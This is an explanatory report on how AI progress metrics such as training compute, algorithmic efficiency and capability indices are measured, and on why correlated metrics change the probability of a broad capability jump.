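# Correlated AI metrics and the probability of a broad capability jump

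## How AI progress is measured and what counts as a jump

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no single measure of progress, so researchers track several metrics over time, such as the computation used to train a model, the computation needed to achieve a given result, and models' scores on standard tests. Forecasters often extrapolate each metric separately and assign each its own probability of a sudden jump. But many of these metrics depend on the same budgets, chips and ideas, so a jump in one may well come with jumps in others. How likely that is depends first on what the metrics measure and how large a change must be to count as a jump.

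### Compute, algorithms and scores

Training compute is the arithmetic computers do while a model learns from data. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

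Algorithmic efficiency is how well developers use compute, measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes a tenth of that this year, efficiency has risen tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper models capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same recipe and differ only in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6, each year.

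The least certain term is k, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold, with the LLaMA 2 family alone implying fourfold and the LLaMA 3.1 family twentyfold. The gain also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at very small budgets, around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.9 compared with the LSTM, an older kind of network. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a factor of 352 by itself. A figure for algorithmic efficiency is therefore hard to interpret without the scale at which it holds. Gains in efficiency are also clearer in small models than in the best ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the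 smallest amount of compute needed to reach a given score has fallen fast, while at the frontier the share of performance explained by scale has risen from 77% to 88%.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows about thirtyfold a year, though it could be anywhere from 5-fold to 250-fold given the range that Ho and colleagues report for efficiency growth.

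The third kind of metric is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best score has risen from 18% to 98.5%, according to the November 2026 charts of Globaia, a website that compiles public data on AI. A score that high leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Epoch AI points out that models with very different abilities can get similar scores when those scores are near 0% or 100%.

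Statisticians correct for this squeeze by converting a score p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A rise from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds from 0 to about 0.41, while a rise from 90% to 96% increases them from 2.20 to 3.18, a gain of 0.98. The second gain is more than twice as large because it removes three fifths of the remaining failures, while the first removes a fifth. However, log-odds can also magnify noise near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, and a gain of that size can be noise on a test with a few faulty questions, which Ho and colleagues note is common enough.

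Single benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once scores near the maximum, so Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each model one score based on its results across many benchmarks (41 in a mid-2026 edition). It assumes that the log-odds of success on each benchmark rise linearly with a single underlying capability. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through long intermediate steps before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

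### Trend, surprise and jump

A trend is the path a metric would follow if its recent rate of progress continued. A surprise is the part of a change that the trend, or an earlier forecast, did not predict. A jump is a surprise larger than a threshold stated in advance.

FLOP, percentages and index points cannot be compared directly, so it helps to express surprises in years. AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden advances in the history of technology, divides the new progress by the previous yearly rate and then subtracts the years that passed. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because of the subtraction,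 the method finds no discontinuity when a metric stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress in a day.

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities equal to ten or a hundred years of progress on the earlier trend, but AI metrics move so fast that months are a more useful unit. At fivefold growth a year, a training run ten times larger than the trend predicts is about 17 months ahead of it. When the trend's growth rate is uncertain, so is the size of the jump in months. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency above the trend equals about 15 months of progress at the central estimate of sixfold a year, but 20 months if the true rate is fourfold and only 9 if it is twentyfold.

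GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI score of 150. By November 2026 the best score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia's reading of Epoch AI's data. At 14 points a year, that 24-point gain would have taken almost 21 months. It took about 15, which put progress five to six months ahead of that pace. Nearly all of that lead came after June 2026, when the leading model was still less than a month ahead. The gain counts as a jump if the threshold is three months but not if it is a year, so the threshold has to be set first. The measurement is also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the leading models of mid-2026 extend about three points either way, or some two and a half months of progress, and each refit of the index can shift earlier scores by a few points.

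The choice of trend matters even more than the error bars. Models without the reasoning technique improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 24 points would be four years of progress. The jump therefore looks enormous against the older trend but modest against the newer one. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts researchers keep the old trend after one discontinuity and start a new one after two in a row.

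A lasting change of slope differs from a jump, but the two look alike on a chart in the first months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024. Ho and colleagues found a similar break in their own data, but their detection method also wrongly detected one an average of 38% of the time in artificial data with no acceleration. The slope may be changing again. According to Globaia's summary of a 5 November 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

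The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection to all such calculations, which is that test results establish which of two models is better but not by how much. The ECI's equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and score, and other curves fit the data about as well. Measuring in months partly answers this objection. If someone stretches the axis without changing the order of the scores, the trend line and the new score move together, so the trend still reaches that score on the same date. But a jump lies beyond the scores already on the chart, and a forecaster must choose a scale on which the trend is straight to extend it that far.

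The ECI and METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) both began rising faster in 2024, and the essay suggests this was partly because the tests had changed. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared that year, and they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do. The essay calls this explanation far from conclusive. If it is right, the acceleration in one metric is not fully independent confirmation of the acceleration in the other.

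### Chances that go together

If a metric has a 10% chance of a jump next year, about ten out of a hundred imagined runs of that year would contain one. This 10% is the metric's marginal probability, which is its chance of a jump without taking other metrics into account. Two events are independent if learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of both only if they are independent.

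If a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark each have a 10% chance of a jump in a given year, and the two are independent, the chance that both jump is 1%. If both respond to the same new training method, mathematics might instead jump in six of every ten years in which coding does, which raises the chance of a double jump to 6%. Each benchmark still has a 10% chance of a jump, so the expected number of jumps is the same, but they coincide more often. The chance of at least one jump in a year therefore falls from 19% to 14%.

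Correlation measures how strongly two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together). If we score a jump as 1 and no jump as 0, the two benchmarks in the example have a correlation of about 0.56. Their marginal probabilities alone don't determine the chance that both jump, which could be 1%, 6%, or anything else from 0% to 10%. Likewise, separate forecasts for each metric don't determine the chance that many metrics jump together, which is what matters here.

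Breadth matters because it changes what people can do about a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists a decisive advantage for one party among the things a discontinuity could bring, though the group was unconvinced by the arguments that AI will see a large one. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes the related point that gradual progress leaves more warning and more time to prepare safeguards. Both points concern how sudden a change is, not how many kinds of work it affects. If a jump is confined to one domain, such as software engineering, the rest of the economy stays roughly as it was. Programmers can move to tasks that the new models still do badly, and a regulator can put its few specialists on one problem. A broad jump changes many tasks in the same months, so the neighbouring occupations that displaced workers might have moved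 into change as well, and the regulator's specialists have several problems at once.

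## Defining a broad jump, and why multiplying probabilities fails

Suppose a forecaster follows ten metrics and gives each a 5% chance of a jump next year. A jump in AI progress could mean that at least one metric jumps, that all ten do, or that at least k do, with k fixed in advance. It could also mean that an index combining the ten jumps, regardless of how many individual metrics do. A broad jump means that at least k of n metrics jump within the same period, so a forecast of a broad jump means little unless it states k, n and the period.

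If the ten metrics were independent, the chance of a year without any jump would be 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, which leaves a 40.1% chance of at least one. The chance that all ten jump would be 0.05¹⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion. The binomial formula gives the probability that exactly j metrics jump as C(10, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ʲ, where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j metrics from ten. Adding up the terms gives an 8.6% chance of at least two jumps and a 0.0064% chance of at least five, or about once in 15,700 years.

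For the index, the answer also depends on how its makers combine the metrics. Suppose the index is a plain average of ten independent surprises that follow bell curves of equal width. If each metric has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold each year, the average exceeds that same threshold about once in ten million years, because independent surprises mostly cancel out.

The same ten forecasts therefore support both "a 40% chance of a jump" and "practically no chance of a jump". The tiny probabilities depend entirely on assuming independence. This is a poor starting assumption because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out.

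### What the separate probabilities allow

If we don't know how events depend on one another, their separate probabilities give only a range for their joint probability. The mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet worked out the limits of this range, which are called the Fréchet bounds.

The bounds for the ten metrics can be derived by counting. In 1,000 imagined versions of next year, each metric jumps in 50, for a total of 500 jumps. Dependence changes only how those jumps are distributed across the versions. If no two jumps ever occur in the same version, they fill 500 versions, so the chance of at least one jump is 50% and the chance of all ten is zero. If all ten metrics always jump together, the jumps fill only 50 versions, so both chances are 5%. The chance of at least one jump can't be lower than 5%, and the chance of all ten can't be higher, because each metric jumps in exactly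 50 versions.

Each year in which at least k metrics jump accounts for at least k of the 500 jumps, so there can be at most 500/k such years. For k = 5, the limit is 100 years in 1,000, or 10%. Dependence between the metrics can reach this limit if exactly five metrics jump in each of 100 years, and the five vary so that each metric jumps in 50 of those years.

| Event | If independent | If all ten always jump together | Fréchet bounds |
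|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 jumps | 40.1% | 5% | 5% to 50% |
| At least 2 jump | 8.6% | 5% | 0% to 25% |
| At least 3 jump | 1.2% | 5% | 0% to 16.7% |
| At least 5 jump | 1 in 15,700 | 5% | 0% to 10% |
| At least 8 jump | 1 in 620 million | 5% | 0% to 6.25% |
| All 10 jump | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% | 0% to 5% |

When the metrics have unequal chances, dividing the total by k can overstate the limit. Salako (2025) proves the exact formula for the limit in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*. Suppose one metric has a 32% chance of a jump and the other nine have 2% each, for a total of 50%. Dividing by 2 caps the chance of at least two jumps at 25%. But at least one of those jumps must come from the nine 2% metrics, whose chances add up to only 18%, so the true cap is 18%.

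Because the total is fixed at 500 jumps, positive dependence makes broad jumps likelier and years with some jump rarer. The chance of a year with some jump equals 0.5 divided by the average number of metrics that jump in such years. Under independence that average is about 1.25, which gives 40%. If an average of five metrics jumped in such years, only 10% of years would contain a jump. Broad jumps do not become likelier when k is very small, because two independent jumps often coincide by luck. The chance of at least two metrics jumping in the same year is 8.6% under independence but 5% if all ten always jump together.

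A period without any jumps is therefore weak evidence against a broad jump. If years are independent, the chance of five years without any jump is 8% when the ten metrics are independent of one another and 77% when they always jump together. A forecaster who trusts the 5% figures should see such a period as a sign of dependence, although it might also mean that 5% was too high.

Data on pairs of metrics narrow the range of possible probabilities for a broad jump but don't give an exact value. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) credits Rüger (1978) with the cap for arbitrary dependence and derives tighter caps for events that are independent in pairs. Even the tighter caps allow a wide range. Suppose all ten metrics jump in 0.25% of years, exactly one jumps in 47.5% (each metric equally often), and none jumps in the rest. Each metric still has a 5% chance of jumping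 in a given year, and any two jump together in 0.25% of years, exactly the 5% of 5% that independence requires. Every pair is therefore independent, yet all ten jump together once in 400 years, far more often than the once in 10 trillion years found by multiplying their probabilities.

Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union*, derive bounds from the probabilities that small groups of events occur together, so reliable probabilities for three or more metrics jumping together would help narrow the range. A forecaster with only a handful of past jumps can hardly estimate them. A model in which a common factor drives all ten metrics replaces the missing estimates with an assumption, and so gives a single probability within the range.

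### Threshold, period and distinct metrics

A higher threshold makes jumps rarer, which makes the probability of a broad jump more sensitive to what one assumes about dependence. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress in 38 historical trends. Of these, 39 were worth more than a century, and only 14 of those 39 also broke clearly from a well-formed trend. In the ten-metric example, if a higher threshold cuts each metric's chance from 5% to 1%, the Fréchet cap on the probability of at least five jumps falls fivefold, from 10% to 2%. The probability under independence falls about 2,600-fold, to 1 in 41 million.

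Coincidences are more likely over longer periods. Even if every metric and every year is independent, there is a 5.3% chance that at least five of the ten metrics will each jump at some point in a five-year window. The chance that at least five jump in the same calendar year during that window is about 0.03%. But a period can also be too short, because testers may need months to run a new model on every benchmark. A quarterly count could then split one broad jump into two narrow ones.

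The metrics also have to be distinct. If all ten were versions of one coding test, they would jump together almost 5% of the time, and the jump would still be narrow. Five near-copies among the ten would satisfy k = 5 on their own.

Real benchmark collections contain near-copies. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed the scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking, and found that the six together carry about as much independent information as 1.7 unrelated tests. Removing one of them, MMLU-Pro, changed that figure by less than 0.02. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 54 benchmarks using rank correlation, which considers only the order in which two tests place the models. It selected benchmarks one at a time, each time adding the one least like those already chosen. Once it had chosen 12, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of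 at least 0.7 with at least one of them.

Filtering out correlated metrics is nevertheless a poor way to decide which domains are separate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Part of that correlation comes from the models' ages, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost any benchmark. But abilities in different domains can also genuinely improve together, and dropping every metric that correlates with another would exclude the joint improvement that makes a jump broad.

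Grouping metrics by the tasks they contain and counting each group once is safer, though it leaves a small n. Statistical grouping can also leave few groups. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) finds four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks over many steps), and older question-answering tests.

### How a few components can move an index

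With an index, the forecaster doesn't have to choose k, but a large gain on one test can look the same as a small gain on every test. A plain average of ten scores rises five points if every score rises five points, or if one score rises 50 with the others unchanged.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's Intelligence Index. The hallucination rate, which is how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one, fell from 92% to 51%. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work through a computer's command line, rose from 40% to 59%. By Artificial Analysis's published weights, these two components make up 15% of the index and account for about four of the six points. Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of tasks from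 44 occupations.

The same effect can occur in later versions of the index. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives four of the nine evaluations 15% of the weight each, so a 40-point gain on a coding test such as FrontierCode 2.0 would raise the index by six points. Nearly identical tests add to the problem because each is weighted separately. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which compared 12 tests of AI for the physical world, argues that average scores are misleading when the tests are correlated.

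The ECI can also hide uneven gains, even though it is not a plain average. Epoch AI gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks and requires only four results per model, so a new model's score may rest on a few tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index from one field's benchmarks at a time, and a model might score 160 on mathematics and 155 overall. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's models have been relatively stronger at software for most of their generations. Such comparisons can reveal a one-off jump in a single field, but they can't show whether one field improves faster than another over the years, because Epoch AI scales every version of the index to rise at the same overall pace.

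An index can also jump when none of its parts does. The average of ten independent surprises varies only about a third as much as each one, so a much smaller move is unusual for it. If every metric ran 0.6 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above trend, the average would pass its 5% threshold of 0.52, while each metric would be far below its own threshold of 1.64.

### Two checks of breadth

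A reader can check whether an index jump was broad by calculating the share of metrics that passed the threshold. If eight of ten distinct metrics passed it, the jump was broad by most definitions, and if only one did, it was narrow. Repeating the count at a lower and a higher threshold helps, because a single count leaves out metrics that just miss the cut-off.

The other check, for benchmark scores, is the spread of log-odds gains around their mean, measured by their standard deviation. Each gain is the rise in a benchmark's log-odds minus the rise its trend predicted. Suppose ten benchmarks all stood at 50% and their trends predicted no change. After an even release, five stand at 60% and five at 65%, gains of about 0.4 and 0.6. After a lopsided release, one stands at 98.4% and nine at 52.5%, gains of about 4.1 and 0.1. The mean gain is about 0.5 in both cases, but the standard deviation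 is 0.1 for the even release and 1.2 for the lopsided one. With a threshold of 0.3, the share of metrics above it is ten out of ten for the even release and one out of ten for the lopsided one.

A small spread indicates a broad jump only if the mean is large, because the spread is also small in an ordinary year, when every metric stays close to its trend. Some of the spread is noise. On a test of 100 questions with scores near 50%, chance alone gives the difference between two models a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 in log-odds. Benchmarks also differ in sensitivity. In Epoch AI's formula, a score's log-odds equal α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The same rise in C therefore produces twice the gain on a benchmark with twice the slope. Dividing each gain by α corrects for this if the formula fits. Training compute and algorithmic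 efficiency have no log-odds, so their surprises have to be compared in months.

### Choosing metrics after seeing the results

All these calculations assume that the forecaster named the metrics in advance. Suppose there are 100 independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of a jump in a given year. At least five of them will jump in 56% of years. A commentator could then pick five that jumped and five that didn't, and truthfully report that five of ten metrics jumped. If the ten had been named in advance, the chance of at least five jumping would have been 1 in 15,700.

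The bias can arise without bad faith. AI Impacts began its historical study with about ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been discontinuous, then looked for related metrics. More than half of the 38 trends contained a jump of over ten years, but AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar trends. AI developers also choose which results to announce with a new model. Epoch AI acknowledges that these results may be cherry-picked, and it also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable.

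Revisions to an index raise the same problem. Artificial Analysis first described Astra as performing similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, in a summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The six-point lead came with version 4.3, which used a harder Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with one of office workflows. The company had already planned these changes for a later version, and they may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who counts those six points towards a jump is relying partly on tests added to the index after the model came out.

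The remedy is to set the list of benchmarks, the thresholds and the period before the next models appear. The list also needs updating, because one full of tests that models have almost mastered, such as ARC-AGI-1, would miss a broad jump. Forecasters can replace such tests on a schedule announced in advance, and count each new benchmark only from the period after they add it.

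## How investment, compute and algorithms drive one another

Developers use investment to buy compute, which they use to train larger models and run experiments. The experiments yield better algorithms, and the better models bring in revenue that attracts more investment. A surprise anywhere in this loop can spread to other metrics, though this may take anywhere from a few weeks to several years.

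### The loop and its delays

Capital spending on AI, including chips and data centres, is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

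Investment adds compute fastest at existing sites. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI launched in 2024, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 200,000 in under six months. New chip factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in investment partly raises the price of existing chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd sees hints of rising compute prices, which he would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

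Training a model and testing it before release take further time. METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic found that the company finished training a model codenamed Model 3 in August or September, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter thezvi, identifies Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, as a variant of that model. The gain therefore appeared on public benchmarks one to three months after training ended.

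Developers use the same chips for training, experiments and serving customers. While the supply is fixed, a larger training run leaves fewer chips for experiments, which can delay algorithmic gains. Over a few months, this competition makes training compute and algorithmic efficiency less likely to jump together, though a large delivery of new chips makes a joint jump more likely.

The delay between experiments and algorithmic gains is the hardest to estimate. Some experiments improve the next model, while others produce gains only much later. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, attributes a steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

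Better models can attract investment within about a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and new computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023. Investors can also respond to expected revenue before a model has earned anything.

The loop can enlarge a surprise as well as pass it on. If each trip around the loop added a surprise half as large as the one before, the total would eventually be twice the original, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Delays between the steps spread this total over several years. For example, extra investment in 2027 might raise training compute in 2028 and algorithmic efficiency in 2029. Both jumps would then fall within a three-year period, but not within any single year.

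Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, twice as fast as new capacity. This is partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have used their growing revenue and funding to add compute faster than the rest of the world, as Epoch AI points out. This can't continue for long, because a company that doubled its share of the world's compute every year would go from 10% to 80% in three years. Once the leading companies use most of the supply, their growth will depend on total chip production, and a surprise in production will affect all of them. Their training compute may then be more correlated than it has been.

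### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Models have grown larger while their algorithms have improved, so researchers have to infer how much each contributed. They usually estimate how much compute alone should have improved models, then credit algorithms with the rest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Ho led both this study and the later one that produced the sixfold estimate.

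*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual assumption as C = A × T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A = C/T. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Under this formula, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. The alternative formula gives a capability of 10 × 10 = 100, and doubling A changes nothing. If T rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000. A researcher who assumed the usual formula would calculate that A had risen from 10 to 100, a tenfold algorithmic gain in a year when the algorithms did not improve. An unexpected change in compute would therefore appear as a surprise in both metrics.

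Real algorithms seem to lie between these formulas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that developers using the most compute have raised their efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands, while gains for small models have been closer to those from better hardware. The 2024 study considered a similar effect, in which newer algorithms make error fall faster with scale, and judged it negligible. The fitted effect was tiny, and a model that relied on it predicted about as poorly as models with no algorithmic progress.

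The later paper compared algorithms in controlled experiments. The 2024 study relied on existing models, and because newer models tend to use more compute, the effects of compute and release date are hard to separate. However, the later paper's largest gains come from extrapolating far beyond the budgets it tested, so its evidence that scale matters is stronger than its evidence for any particular factor.

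If some algorithmic gains appear only at scale, a compute shortage makes them harder to discover as well as to use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore predicts that limits on compute will slow algorithmic progress, perhaps substantially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers developed algorithms suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. In that case, a shortage might lead them to look for other improvements, and algorithmic efficiency would depend less on compute than past progress suggests.

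Measurement errors push the correlation the other way. Because researchers calculate A as C/T, overestimating a model's training compute by a factor of two makes its algorithms look half as good. The two metrics then appear to move in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to AI progress. The error cancels out in effective compute, which is the product of the two.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

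The link between compute and algorithms is weaker if extra research effort can make up for a lack of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so ten times the researchers with the same compute would produce no more than before. At σ = 2, in a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, ten times the researchers would produce about 4.3 times as much.

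Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conflicting estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a surge in research effort could speed up progress even if compute did not keep pace. The alternative model accounts for the growing compute needed for frontier-scale experiments and gives a σ of about zero, which means labour can hardly replace compute. The data are limited, especially on research compute and wages.

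Algorithmic gains that appear only at scale support the near-zero estimate of σ, because experiments on small models can miss them. If σ is near zero, a jump in algorithmic efficiency is likely only when compute is plentiful, so efficiency and training compute will tend to jump together. If labour can replace compute, a software breakthrough could raise efficiency and benchmark scores while training compute stayed on trend.

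### Pretraining and benchmarks out of step

Compute and algorithms both affect pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. OpenAI tracks the result as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct next token in text held back from training. A lower value means better predictions.

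OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8, and Pachocki writes that one at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

Log-perplexity did not fall steadily. Discussing the post, Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The best ECI score rose quickly for much of the time that log-perplexity barely moved.

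Pretraining and benchmark scores both improved quickly in 2026, but a forecaster who used only data from earlier years might conclude that the two were barely related. The main drivers of progress differed between periods, so a correlation estimated in one period may not hold in the next.

Some of the flat stretch may come from the way OpenAI measures loss. With GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokenizer fits 10% more text into each token, an equally good model will have a log-perplexity about 10% higher, which could hide progress after GPT-4. The change can't explain the later fall if OpenAI has kept the same tokenizer since. Mowshowitz says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though OpenAI acknowledges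 that it has little held-out data.

The measure is also narrow, because OpenAI calculated these figures on its own internal code and log-perplexity leaves out the gains from step-by-step reasoning. No one knows the lowest value a model could reach, so equal drops in log-perplexity may represent unequal gains in ability. The series is good evidence that pretraining sped up in 2026, but weak evidence of how much that improved models overall.

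### AI assistance as a shared input

AI models now do some of the research that produces their successors. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching runs, and 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

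The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports that the agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions and 29% of the time at building the environments in which models are trained and tested. It relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise since March. Researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

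AI assistance also runs on compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the company's list prices. A chip shortage would therefore reduce both the number of experiments and the AI labour available to plan and analyse them. This dependence also makes it hard to separate the effects of AI assistance from those of compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, when both Codex use and the supply of compute were growing.

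When coding gets faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor. METR (2026) models research as a combination of coding and other work, and applies the model to an eightfold rise in code output per contributor at Anthropic. In the simplest version, research speeds up by a factor of 8^β, where β is coding's share of the work. If that share were a third, the pace of research would only double.

In its November investigation, METR tried to explain the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025. The Indian Express gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure and reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Taken literally, that means AI use accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and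 progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot check this breakdown, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Given these uncertainties, METR estimates that the true acceleration is between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic's own estimate for Fable 5.2, 1.88 times, is within that range. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that a change of slope now fits the scores better than a one-time jump.

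OpenAI's figures show a smaller speedup than Anthropic's. According to iXBT, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. The baselines and versions of the index differ, so the gap between the companies is uncertain, but it is still a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

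METR's finding doesn't settle whether labour can replace compute, either. Anthropic's compute was still growing, though no faster than before, and the AI assistance used some of it. The finding does suggest that better research tools can push many benchmark scores above trend without an unexpected increase in training compute. The same assistant can help with pretraining, later training and data preparation, so improving it may affect many metrics at once, though unevenly.

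### What correlation does to effective compute

The effect of such dependence is easiest to calculate for effective compute, whose logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each of these two metrics has a yearly surprise with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten and 0.3 is a factor of two. If ρ is the correlation between the surprises, the standard deviation of their sum is

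√(0.3² + 0.3² + 2ρ × 0.3 × 0.3).

The standard deviation around trend is 0.42 orders of magnitude with no correlation and 0.55 with a correlation of 0.7. A result one order of magnitude above trend is therefore 2.36 standard deviations away in the first case and 1.81 in the second. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least that far above trend rises from about 0.9% to 3.5%. At thirtyfold growth a year, a result one order of magnitude above trend is about eight months ahead of it.

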